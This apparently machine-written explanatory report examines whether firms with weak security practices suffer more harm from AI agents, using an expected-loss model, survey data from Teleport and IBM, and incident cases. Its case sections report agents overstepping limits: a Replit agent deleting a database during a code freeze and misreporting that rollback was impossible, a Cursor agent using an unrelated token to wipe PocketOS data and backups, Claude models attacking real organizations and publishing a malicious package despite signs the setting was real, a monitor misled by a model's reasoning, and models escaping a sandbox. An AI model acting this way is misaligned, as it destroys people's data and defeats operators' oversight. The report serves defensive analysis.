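# Organizational maturity and the safety of firms deploying AI agents

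## What is organizational maturity in a firm that runs AI agents?

In information technology, organizational maturity is how consistently a firm carries out the practices that limit, record and reverse what people and software do in its systems. Auditors and customers have graded firms on it for decades, mostly to judge whether a supplier could deliver reliable software or keep data safe. The idea has a new use now that firms give AI agents credentials and let them act in live systems, the ones that hold real customers' records and move real money.

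Security agencies already treat organizational maturity and agent safety together. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six agencies from five countries, ends with a list of ordinary security measures that a firm should have in place before it installs any agent. Such advice rests on the empirical claim that firms with poor practices come to more harm from their agents, and testing that claim requires some definitions.

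### AI agents and the firms around them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and uses tools to act, for example by running code, changing records or sending messages, whereas a chatbot produces an answer and leaves a person to act on it. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating until it finishes or needs human input. It gives the example of an agent filing expenses from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt, sorts the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, the agent may pause and ask whether to check the expense policy before trying again.

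*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. It documents 30 widely used products, each of which had to be able to work with little oversight, handle loosely specified instructions and make at least three tool calls toward a goal without step-by-step direction. Each also needed write access, meaning it could change things on a computer. Write access matters a great deal for a firm's safety, because software that can only read a customer file may leak it but cannot delete it.

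The developer is the firm that builds the AI model or the agent product and supplies it to others. The deployer is the firm that uses an agent in its own operations. Large software companies are often both.

Estimates of how many firms use agents vary widely. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, described in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40 percent of respondents at firms with at least $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents in some part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller firms the share stayed at 22 percent. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 16 percent of businesses used any AI and 7 percent of those used agents, or about 1 percent of all businesses. The UK survey includes very small firms, which seldom use AI, so the two results describe different populations.

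### One deployment, step by step

Suppose a wholesaler buys an agent to read suppliers' invoices as they arrive by email, match each one to a purchase order and enter a payment in the accounting system.

The agent has to log in before it can do any of this. The wholesaler can create a separate identity for the agent or let it use the account of the clerk who set it up, which is easier. The firm also has to choose the kind of credential. A static credential is a password, key or token that stays valid for a long time and works for whoever holds it, so a thief who copies one can keep using it in the agent's name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise firms to replace static credentials with ones that expire when the job is done.

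Then the wholesaler decides what the identity may do. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. This agent needs one mailbox, the purchase orders and the power to enter payments. If it can also open payroll files or edit suppliers' bank details, it is over-privileged. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without a managed identity and least-privilege roles can read or change sensitive data beyond what the firm intended. Microsoft also notes, in its documentation for one class of agents, that anyone who can interact with them might receive answers based on the agent's full access unless the firm has set guardrails. A warehouse worker with no right to open supplier contracts could then learn their terms by asking an agent that can open them.

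An agent's tools are the services it can call. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The wholesaler might allow reading, require approval for payments above $5,000 and block deletion. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They single out actions where an error would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records. But Anthropic reports that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the repeated approval requests.

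While an agent runs, the firm needs to log which person or program did what, and when. If the agent works through a clerk's account, the log will show any wrong payment it makes under the clerk's name. Agents also take many steps, which makes their logs long and repetitive, so a reviewer can easily miss the line that matters.

Finally, the wholesaler keeps a backup of its accounts from before the agent started, preferably somewhere the agent cannot access with its credential. Nobody at the firm knows whether the backup works until someone has tried to restore it.

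### Who decides what

The wholesaler controls only part of this, because the agent's developer and the cloud or software provider, which may be the same company, have already made some of the choices.

| Choice | Developer | Cloud or software provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and access | Builds support for separate identities and narrow roles | Runs the login and permission system | Decides which identity the agent gets and what it can reach |
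| Tools | Decides which connections the product supports | Offers the services that the agent calls | Chooses which connections to switch on |
| Approval | Sets the defaults | Enforces the limits set in its own service | Decides which actions wait for a person |
| Records | Makes the agent produce a usable trail | Records activity in its own service | Keeps the records and reads them |
| Recovery | Offers ways to return to an earlier version | Keeps the service running | Backs up its own data and tests the copy |

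The split of security responsibilities between provider and customer depends on what the firm buys. Microsoft divides an AI service into a platform (the model and the machines it runs on), an application built on the platform, and people's use of the application. A customer that rents only infrastructure and brings its own model has to secure the model, the application and the data. One that builds on a ready-made platform secures the application and its use. With a finished product, the provider also secures the application, but according to Microsoft the customer is still responsible for user training, identity and access, and data governance. AvePoint's *The Microsoft 365 Shared Responsibility Model Explained* also lists backup as the customer's responsibility under every type of service, though AvePoint sells backup software and so has a commercial interest in this claim.

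A firm that buys a finished agent avoids much of the technical work but still has to make almost all the decisions about access. It also depends on controls that the product may lack. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 products, including 13 business platforms. For seven of those platforms, they found documentation of optional guardrails that the customer could set up, but none of sandboxing, which contains an agent's errors in a sealed-off area. Four of the 30 products had no documented way to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues call this kind of agent a "joint product" of the platform and the business user, neither of whom can fully see or control the other's part. A careful deployer can therefore have an incident that better practice on its own side would not have prevented.

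### Five practices that an outsider can check

An observer must be able to measure a firm's maturity without knowing whether the firm has had an incident. If "mature" meant "has had no incidents", the claim that mature firms are safer would be true by definition. Five practices can be measured this way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2024), includes all five in version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework, a much longer catalogue of security outcomes for organizations of any size.

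The most basic part of maturity is an up-to-date inventory of the firm's hardware, software, services and data. The inventory should also show who is responsible for each agent and what the agent can access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and denying access to any agent missing from it.

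For access control, NIST asks firms to define permissions in a policy, enforce them and review them, following least privilege and separation of duties. Separation of duties means that no single person or program can complete a sensitive transaction alone. An auditor can check how many agents have their own identity, or how old the oldest working key is.

A firm needs to monitor its agents' logs as well as keep them, because unread logs only help investigators after an incident. The auditor might ask how long the firm would take to notice an agent doing something outside its task.

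Change control is the testing and approval of changes to a live system before they take effect. In a firm that runs agents, it covers both the changes an agent makes, such as editing records or installing code, and the changes the firm makes to the agent, such as connecting a new tool, widening a permission or moving to a new version of the model. A firm that reviews only the agent's changes has incomplete change control. Change control is also the usual stage for catching misconfigurations, which are settings that leave a system open or unprotected even though the software works as designed.

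The fifth practice is tested recovery. NIST's wording is that backups are "created, protected, maintained, and tested". Testing is what separates firms, because most can point to a backup but fewer can say when they last restored one.

### How assessors grade maturity

NIST's four Tiers describe how rigorously an organization governs and manages security risk. At Tier 1 (Partial), it deals with risk irregularly and case by case. At Tier 2 (Risk Informed), managers have approved certain practices but may not have made them policy for the whole organization. At Tier 3 (Repeatable), the organization has formal policies, carries them out as intended and reviews them. At Tier 4 (Adaptive), it also adjusts its practices based on past events and early warning signs. NIST encourages a firm to move to a higher Tier when its risks or legal mandates are greater, or when the benefit justifies the cost,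 so a low Tier does not by itself mean that a firm is failing.

Drata, a compliance software company, points out that the Tiers do not measure the maturity of processes over time the way traditional maturity models do. The best known of these models, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), grew out of a method for judging software contractors to the US military. It has five levels: initial, managed, defined, quantitatively managed and optimizing. The model is staged, meaning an organization reaches a level only by meeting all the requirements of that level and those below it. At the second level, individual projects follow a plan; at the third, the whole organization shares standard processes; and at the fourth, it controls those processes with statistics.

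Both scales leave out much that matters for agents, and neither measures harm. A grade usually covers the whole organization, while the agent may be used by a sales team that bought it without telling the IT department. A consistent procedure can also be a bad one, such as a procedure that gives every new agent too much access.

Counting harm is difficult because, under NIST's framework, each organization declares incidents by its own criteria, so the same event may count as an incident at one firm and a routine support ticket at another. A usable definition is narrower and covers only events in which an agent or system causes or permits actual harm. When the wholesaler's agent enters the same payment twice, the duplicate is a near miss if the approver rejects it and an incident if the money leaves the account. The definition excludes attempted attacks, suspicions and laboratory demonstrations.

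### What maturity is not

Size is the trait most likely to be mistaken for maturity. Large firms have security departments, but they also have more to keep track of. In mid-2026 the Office for National Statistics, Britain's statistics agency, found that larger businesses were much more likely than smaller ones to be unsure how much they used AI. The agency treats this as an early indication and suggests that the question may be harder for larger businesses to answer. An inventory is meant to remove that difficulty.

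Confidence is also a poor guide to maturity. *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (Alger, 2026) reports on a survey by the security vendor Cequence and the research firm EMA. In it, 94 percent of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, but only a third of agents had least-privilege access. Their confidence and the latter figure can hardly both be right unless the other 6 percent run most of the agents. Cequence has reason to publicize such a gap, but its explanation is plausible. It attributes the confidence to written policies, which few firms enforce with technical controls.

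Security spending and heavy use of AI are also distinct from maturity. A bank could have 20,000 employees, a large security budget, a long AI policy and several hundred agents, and still be low in maturity because nobody there can produce a full list of the agents and some still run on keys that a former employee created. The wholesaler, with one agent, narrow permissions and a backup that it restored last month, may be more mature.

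These traits also tend to occur together, which makes firms harder to compare. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, 18 percent of American firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year, compared with 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance. If a survey finds more incidents at firms with a particular control, the reason may only be that those firms are larger.

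### Two versions of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that firms with poor practices have more incidents. The strong form is that poor practices cause more incidents per unit of exposure, meaning a firm's opportunity for incidents, measured, for example, by the number of agents it runs or the number of actions they take.

The same evidence can count against the weak form and fit the strong form. Suppose a mature firm runs 500 agents and has ten incidents in a year, while an immature firm runs ten agents and has two. The mature firm has five times as many incidents, which counts against the weak form, but a tenth as many per agent, which fits the strong form. Even that difference in rates would not show that maturity caused it. The immature firm might have given its agents riskier work, or the mature firm might have tightened its controls only after an earlier incident.

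Which form matters depends on how it will be used. An insurer setting a premium can use the weak form, because it only needs to know which customers will file more claims. A regulator who would require every deployer to replace static credentials needs the strong form, because the rule helps only if changing the practice lowers the rate of harm.

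## How does a weak practice turn an agent's mistake into an incident?

An agent's mistake harms a firm badly only when several other things go wrong. The agent makes an error, or someone misleads it into a harmful action. Its permissions allow the action, nothing stops it, nobody notices while the damage is small, and the firm cannot undo the result. Inventory, access control, monitored logs, change control and tested recovery each address at least one of these failures. This is the main theoretical reason to expect mature firms to lose less from their agents.

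### From an error to a loss

The wholesaler's agent, which enters payments to suppliers, might misread a credit note as an invoice and try to pay $40,000 to a supplier that owes the wholesaler money. The wholesaler has only partial influence over this first link, the error itself, because its likelihood depends mostly on the model and the product around it. Change control helps a little, because the wholesaler can test a new version of the model on last year's documents before switching to it.

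Access control can break the second link. If the agent's identity can only pay against an open purchase order, the accounting system rejects any payment without one, whatever the agent has misread. The wholesaler also needs the inventory, because it can only narrow the credentials it knows about. A forgotten key with wide access could still let the payment through, even if the agent's official permissions look properly restricted.

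The next practice is approval, which is change control applied to the agent's actions. The payment exceeds the wholesaler's $5,000 limit, so a clerk should catch it before the money leaves, as long as the clerk still reads the requests.

The mistake becomes an incident once the payment goes out, and the last two links determine how much harm it does. A daily comparison of payments with purchase orders would reveal the error that afternoon, in time to phone the bank. Without one, the wholesaler might hear of it from its accountant at the end of the year, after the agent has made the same mistake with other credit notes. Tested recovery restores damaged records, but it cannot bring back money or recall a leaked customer file, so a firm has to rely almost entirely on the earlier links to protect against those harms.

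### Expected loss

The chain can be written as a formula:

> expected loss = actions × chance of a harmful attempt × chance that permissions allow it × chance that it is not stopped × loss per incident

The product of the first four terms is the expected number of incidents, meaning the average over many periods. Noticing and undoing the damage change the size of the loss, so they have no probability of their own. However, monitoring that can halt an agent mid-task belongs in the fourth term.

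Two invented firms each run 10,000 agent actions a month. They use the same model, which attempts something harmful once in every 1,000 actions. Firm A's permissions allow 10 percent of those attempts, 30 percent of the allowed attempts go unstopped, and each incident costs $5,000. Firm B has broad permissions, few approvals and a backup that nobody has tried to restore. Its permissions allow 80 percent of the attempts, 90 percent of the allowed attempts go unstopped, and each incident costs $100,000. The last column shows Firm A after it has expanded its use of agents thirtyfold.

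| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm A, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Harmful attempts | 10 | 10 | 300 |
| Attempts that permissions allow | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Expected incidents | 0.3 | 7.2 | 9 |
| Loss per incident | $5,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss | $1,500 | $720,000 | $45,000 |

With equal use, Firm B loses 480 times as much as Firm A, although their agents err equally often. Firm B is eight times worse on permissions, three times worse on stopping and twenty times worse on loss per incident, and these differences multiply. After the expansion, Firm A has more incidents than Firm B but loses a sixteenth as much.

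Counting incidents alone can hide an improvement. If Firm B copied Firm A's recovery practices and nothing else, its expected loss would fall from $720,000 to $36,000, but it would still have 7.2 incidents. Copying only Firm A's permissions would cut incidents to 0.9 but leave a larger expected loss of $90,000.

Model quality matters most at firms with the weakest controls. A model that made half as many harmful attempts would save Firm B $360,000 a month and Firm A $750.

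### When the links fail together

Multiplying averages in this way gives the right answer only if the links are independent, meaning that an attempt that gets past one link is no more likely than any other to get past the next. A single weakness can make them dependent. Suppose the one attempt that Firm A's permissions allow uses an administrator's key that also bypasses the approval step and gives access to the backups. Even if Firm A's approvals stop 70 percent of harmful actions in a drill, they can't stop this one, and the damage is similar to Firm B's. Firm A should then expect one incident and a loss of $100,000, about 67 times the figure in the table.

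One harmful attempt can also lead to others. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation by acting on it. An agent that is denied permission for an action may also look for another way to finish its task, so permissions that work can lead to more attempts.

### Two deleted databases

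Public cases can show whether real incidents follow the chain, but not how often weak practices lead to harm, because firms rarely publish the mistakes their controls caught. Catalogs that count many incidents only partly solve this problem.

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to change nothing. The agent deleted his live database anyway. It then told Lemkin that the data was gone and that he couldn't roll back to an earlier version, according to the technology blogger Vanlightly. Lemkin tried the rollback and recovered his data.

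The freeze was only an instruction, so it may have made a harmful attempt less likely, but the agent still had the access it needed to carry one out. Recovery worked only because Lemkin checked for himself whether it was possible. A firm that has restored a backup before does not have to rely on the agent to know whether it can.

The PocketOS case is better documented, because the customer and its cloud provider each published an account. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test copy of the system when it hit a credential mismatch. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by the company's founder, the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It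 found a token in a file unrelated to the task and used it to send a single command to Railway, the cloud provider. Within nine seconds, the command had deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume.

Both sides agree that the token could do far more than add and remove web domains, which was its purpose. They disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower one. Crane complains that every Railway token in effect gave full access, and that nothing warned him when he created this one. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's account, says the company offered several levels of access and this token had the broadest. Abdelwahab concedes, though, that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Both sides may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited to a workspace,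 a project or one environment within a project, but none is limited to one kind of action, such as managing domains. A token for the live project might therefore still have allowed the deletion.

Nothing stopped the command either. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The API, through which software sends commands, deleted volumes immediately, so the agent lacked a protection that human users had. Crane had also given the agent written rules, and Cursor's own instructions forbade destructive commands that the user had not requested. He concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

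PocketOS noticed quickly, and Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the most recent backup he could restore was three months old. The next morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had records of them. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway turned out to have off-site disaster backups as well. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway both say the data has been restored. The incident therefore caused some 30 hours of disruption rather than the permanent loss of three months of records that seemed likely when Crane wrote his post.

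The deletion would have been a near miss if the token could only manage domains or if the API had imposed a delay, as Railway's now does. A recent copy stored elsewhere would have shortened the outage, and it was the only one of these three safeguards that PocketOS fully controlled. The independence assumption also fails here, as it does with Firm A's administrator key, because the token that allowed the deletion also gave access to the backups.

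### Amazon's Kiro and the question of blame

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an interruption in Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend. The Financial Times later reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper found that the company's AI tools had operator-level permissions and that no rule required a second person to review their changes. In remarks reprinted by The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention and called the results "small but entirely foreseeable".

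Amazon rejects the newspaper's explanation and attributes the interruption to "misconfigured access controls". It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also says the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer asked about it. The two sides also dispute whether there was a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that another event affected AWS "entirely false", while The Decoder cites a narrower denial that a second incident affected a customer-facing AWS service.

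In terms of the formula, Amazon is talking about the chance that permissions allow a harmful action, and its critics are talking about the chance that the agent attempts one. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have caused the same outage. Automated software without AI did far more damage at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. But Gizmodo points out that the agent, not a person, made this error. Amazon's argument would clear the agent of blame only if agents attempt such changes no more often than engineers do. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders cannot check this without error rates for both agents and engineers.

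Both causes were necessary for the outage. With a correctly configured role, the system would have refused the change, and a more cautious agent with the same role might never have tried it. When people call one of them "the cause," they are mostly showing which one they want fixed, whether by themselves or by someone else. Amazon sells Kiro, so an explanation based on access settings protects the product. Crane, whose company stored the token, blames Cursor and Railway. Legal responsibility is a separate question, which contracts and negligence law settle.

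Amazon's version of events supports the claim about organizational maturity better than the other version does. If the fault lay in the access settings, a weak practice turned an agent's bad choice into an outage, as the chain predicts. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an AWS spokesperson as saying that Kiro requests authorization by default before taking any action and that users configure what it may do. So either somebody approved the change or somebody had relaxed the default. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which strengthens the stopping link.

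Amazon has reviewed its operational errors through a formal process for more than two decades, so it is hard to call the firm immature. The Kiro case suggests that a company's practices around one agent can fall well below its overall level of maturity.

### A hijacked tool at Binance

The chain can also start when someone takes control of an AI tool and uses it against its owner. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's incident report. The attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers. On October 20 they used one of those computers and an internal Binance AI tool to gain control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to move the money.

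Binance's monitoring worked in June, when it detected an infected computer. The company replaced the machine and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who his colleagues were. It missed its last good opportunity to stop them in the nine days between October 20 and the theft. Once the theft began, there was very little time to respond, since the attackers emptied the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

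In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, whose company sells software for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, says the only new element was that the victim's own AI became part of the attack. Every other step was conventional, including the use of an overly broad deployment permission, and none required a model. The published accounts do not explain what the AI tool could do or what access it had, so its share of the loss is unknown, and the theft might have succeeded without it. The Binance hack is therefore fairly good evidence about overly broad permissions but weak evidence about agents.

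The formula needs care when a firm is under attack. The two-firm example treats harmful attempts as accidents that occur at a steady rate, but an attacker keeps trying and looks for the widest permissions. The chance of a harmful attempt and the chance that permissions allow it therefore rise together.

The case also shows that a firm can bear a loss its customers mostly avoid. In its *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, Binance promised to cover everything. AFP's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026) reports that the exchange soon replaced 98 percent of its customers' affected assets from its own funds. But no backup could reverse the transfers. Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by November 3, leaving the company to bear the rest.

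### Anthropic's test incidents

In the cases so far, tighter access would have prevented or reduced most of the harm. But Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that the choice of model still matters, even for a deployer with good controls. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The company later found a fourth incident.

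All four happened in security exercises, in which a model must retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice target. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration, which was in an outside partner's test environment according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). As is usual in such exercises, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products.

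So far, this case fits the chain. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic wrote that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. The company also didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic overlooked an open connection in a supplier's system for months, even though it builds some of the world's most capable models and has a large security staff.

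But once they had the access, the models behaved very differently from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company in its written reasoning but attacked anyway, assuming that anything reachable with the right name was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped after concluding that its surroundings were real, but in most reruns it continued. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic reran parts of that episode with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

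In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation, but in September it called the behavior misaligned. It identified a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. It also wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The same caution applies to the "confession" in Crane's title, a list of broken rules that the PocketOS agent produced when Crane asked why it had deleted the data. This after-the-fact explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

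To compare models, Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, against roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. With identical faulty access, the choice of model changed the rate of harmful attempts by a factor of almost three, about as much as Firm A and Firm B differed in stopping them. Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to real systems. The tasks were also unusual because they instructed the models to break into something, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, so the factor of three should not be applied to an agent that processes invoices.

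The assessment describes another failure of independence. When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior. But a newer monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's faulty reasoning that the environment was simulated. A deployer that relies on one AI system to review another's explanations has the same problem. Limits on permissions avoid it because they don't depend on those explanations.

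Two other incidents from the same summer did not depend on a misconfiguration. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online. TechTarget also describes a test, meant to be sealed off, in which OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to get out and reach another company's systems. A review of permissions would not have found that flaw. For a sufficiently capable model, the chance that access controls allow a harmful action depends partly on the model itself.

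## Do firms with weak controls report more agent incidents?

Firms that give their AI systems too much access report far more incidents. But the evidence comes mainly from two studies by companies that sell security products, and neither measures how many agents a firm runs or how much they do. The evidence therefore supports an association between poor practices and incidents better than it supports the claim that poor practices cause more incidents for the same amount of agent use.

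### Access and incidents in Teleport's survey

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) contains the most direct comparison. Teleport sells software that controls access to servers and other infrastructure. In December 2025, a research company telephoned 205 security leaders for Teleport. All of them define, approve or own their firms' security systems. The firms came from seven industries and had from 500 to more than 10,000 employees.

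Seventy percent of these leaders said their AI systems had more access than a person doing the same job would get, with 51 percent saying slightly more and 19 percent significantly more. Thirty-five percent reported a confirmed AI-related incident, and another 24 percent suspected one but could not prove it. Teleport then compared incident rates across different groups of firms.

| Comparison | Weaker or more confident group | Other group | Ratio |
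|---|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged AI or least privilege | 76% | 17% | 4.5 |
| High or low use of static credentials | 67% | 47% | 1.4 |
| Confident in their AI deployment or not | 72% | 33% | 2.2 |

These rates must include suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones. If 70 percent of the firms have a rate of 76 percent and the rest have a rate of 17 percent, the overall rate is 58 percent. That is close to the 59 percent who confirmed or suspected an incident, and far from the 35 percent who confirmed one.

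The same split gives the approximate group sizes, which Teleport does not print. About 109 of roughly 144 firms with over-privileged AI reported an incident, compared with about ten of roughly 61 firms with least privilege. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even though ten is a small count. If the sample were random, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be 68 to 82 percent for the over-privileged group and 10 to 28 percent for the least-privilege group.

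### Suspicion, hindsight and exposure

An incident, as defined earlier, requires actual harm, so suspected incidents should not count. Removing them weakens the result, but firms with over-privileged AI still have the higher rate. The worst case for Teleport's conclusion is that every suspected incident came from those firms. All ten or so incidents at the least-privilege firms would then be confirmed, as would about 62 at the over-privileged firms. The rates would be 17 and 43 percent, a ratio of 2.5. Any other division of the suspected incidents gives a higher ratio. However, the confirmations are self-reported and the published results don't define an incident, so some of these events may have harmed nobody.

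Hindsight bias is harder to rule out. A security chief whose agent has just deleted a database will probably say it had too much access, while one whose agent had the same permissions but no accident may call them appropriate. The group sizes imply that about 91 percent of the firms with an incident described their AI as over-privileged, against about 41 percent of the firms without one. For hindsight to explain the whole difference, half of the firms with an incident would have had to change their answer because of it. That is a lot of firms, but the interviewers asked about access and incidents at the same time, so nobody can check what the respondents would have said beforehand.

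The wording adds some uncertainty too. Teleport describes the groups as having more access than needed or access that fits the task, but the question it reports compared AI's access with a human employee's, which is a different measure. A clerk may already have far too much access, and an agent with the same permissions would then be over-privileged as well. An agent that does the work of three departments may need more access than any one clerk.

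Exposure is the most serious problem. Teleport uses it to explain why 84 percent of financial firms reported an incident, compared with 40 percent of retailers. The company suggests that financial firms are further along in using AI and warns against calling them less secure. The same reasoning could apply to firms with over-privileged AI, but Teleport doesn't apply it to them.

Industry by itself cannot account for the result. Even if every over-privileged firm were in finance and every other firm were in media, which had the lowest rate at 36 percent, the ratio would be only 2.3. Confidence could account for no more than 2.2. The number of agents is another matter, because the survey asked whether a firm had had any incident at all, and the chance of at least one rises quickly with the number of agents:

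> chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − chance per agent)^(number of agents)

Suppose each agent has a 2 percent chance of causing an incident in a year, whatever access it has, and that agents fail independently. A firm with nine agents then has a 17 percent chance of at least one incident, and a firm with 70 agents has a 76 percent chance, which are the two rates in the survey. So if the over-privileged firms ran about eight times as many agents as the others, the rates could be the same even if access had no effect. Nobody knows whether they did. Firms with many agents plausibly find it harder to limit each one's access, so the over-privileged firms probably ran more agents, although eight times as many would be a large difference.

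The survey also covers more than agents. Its definition of AI in infrastructure includes agentic systems, incident-detection tools, and chat interfaces that search a company's internal documents. The chat interfaces were the most common use, at 62 percent, so some of the incidents may have involved software that answered a question badly but could not change anything.

### Credentials, confidence and maturity in the same survey

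The result for static credentials is much weaker than the one for access. Firms that relied little on static credentials still had an incident rate of 47 percent, nearly three times that of the least-privilege firms. A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it, but an agent holding a valid one can still do everything its permissions allow. Teleport argues that static credentials lead firms to give agents more access than they need, but it doesn't show how many firms had both problems, so the two results may partly measure the same thing.

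Confident firms had more than twice the incident rate of the others. Teleport concludes that confidence does not equal safety, which fits the gap between confidence and actual permissions in the Cequence survey. Firms that trust their AI probably use more of it, which could explain the whole difference, so the result doesn't show that confidence is dangerous.

Teleport also writes that access predicted incidents better than industry, confidence or maturity did. This counts in favor of the idea that mature firms are safer, because least privilege is part of organizational maturity. The maturity that Teleport ranked below access was maturity in adopting AI, which 52 percent of the respondents claimed for their firms. Readers can't verify the ranking, because the company prints no incident rates by level of maturity and no model that tests each predictor while holding the others constant.

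Teleport calls least privilege the "highest-ROI intervention" and recommends replacing static credentials, and it sells products for both. This is no reason to think the interviews were false, but commercial interest affects which comparisons a company publishes, and a single survey of 205 firms allows many.

### IBM's 92 percent

The most widely repeated figure on AI access controls comes from an annual data breach study that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM funds, analyzes and publishes. The latest edition covers 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). About one in five reported a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 92 percent lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026).

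This figure alone cannot show that missing controls are related to AI breaches. If 92 percent of all firms lacked such controls, firms with AI breaches would be typical. The figure is informative only when compared with the base rate, the share of all firms in the sample that lacked the controls. IBM reports that 40 percent of organizations used access controls on AI models and data, which suggests a base rate of 60 percent. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a detailed review of the study, gives the exact share with an AI-related incident as 21 percent. Together these figures give approximate counts.

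| Firms in the sample | Number | With an AI-related incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI access controls | 361 | 116 | 32% |
| With AI access controls | 241 | 10 | 4% |

The ratio between the two rates does not depend on how common AI incidents are:

> (0.92 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.08 ÷ 0.40) ≈ 7.7

Firms without controls would then be almost eight times as likely to have had an AI-related incident as firms with them. That would be an even stronger association than Teleport's, but the calculation is valid only if both percentages refer to the same controls, and they probably don't. According to Emerging Europe, the "proper" controls behind the 92 percent include role-based access and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The 40 percent is the share of firms that applied any access controls to AI. A firm that protected its AI with only a shared password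 might be in the 40 percent and, after an incident, also in the 92 percent.

The ratio falls quickly if fewer firms had proper controls. If 20 percent had them instead of 40, the ratio is 2.9. If 8 percent had them, it is exactly 1, and firms with AI incidents would be just as likely to have proper controls as the rest. IBM's article gives both percentages without the wording of either question, so it is reasonable to conclude that the association lies somewhere between none and a factor of about eight. A value near the middle is more plausible than either end, but that is a judgment about how firms probably answered.

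Using the wrong figure as a base rate can greatly change a risk ratio. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 45 percent of the organizations asked had a strict approval process for AI deployments. The researchers asked only the 37 percent that had AI governance policies, so the share of the whole sample was about 17 percent. The report also gives two figures for organizations without AI governance policies: 63 percent in one place and 87 percent in another, where the wording is about policies or processes to mitigate AI risk.

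### A sample in which every firm had a breach

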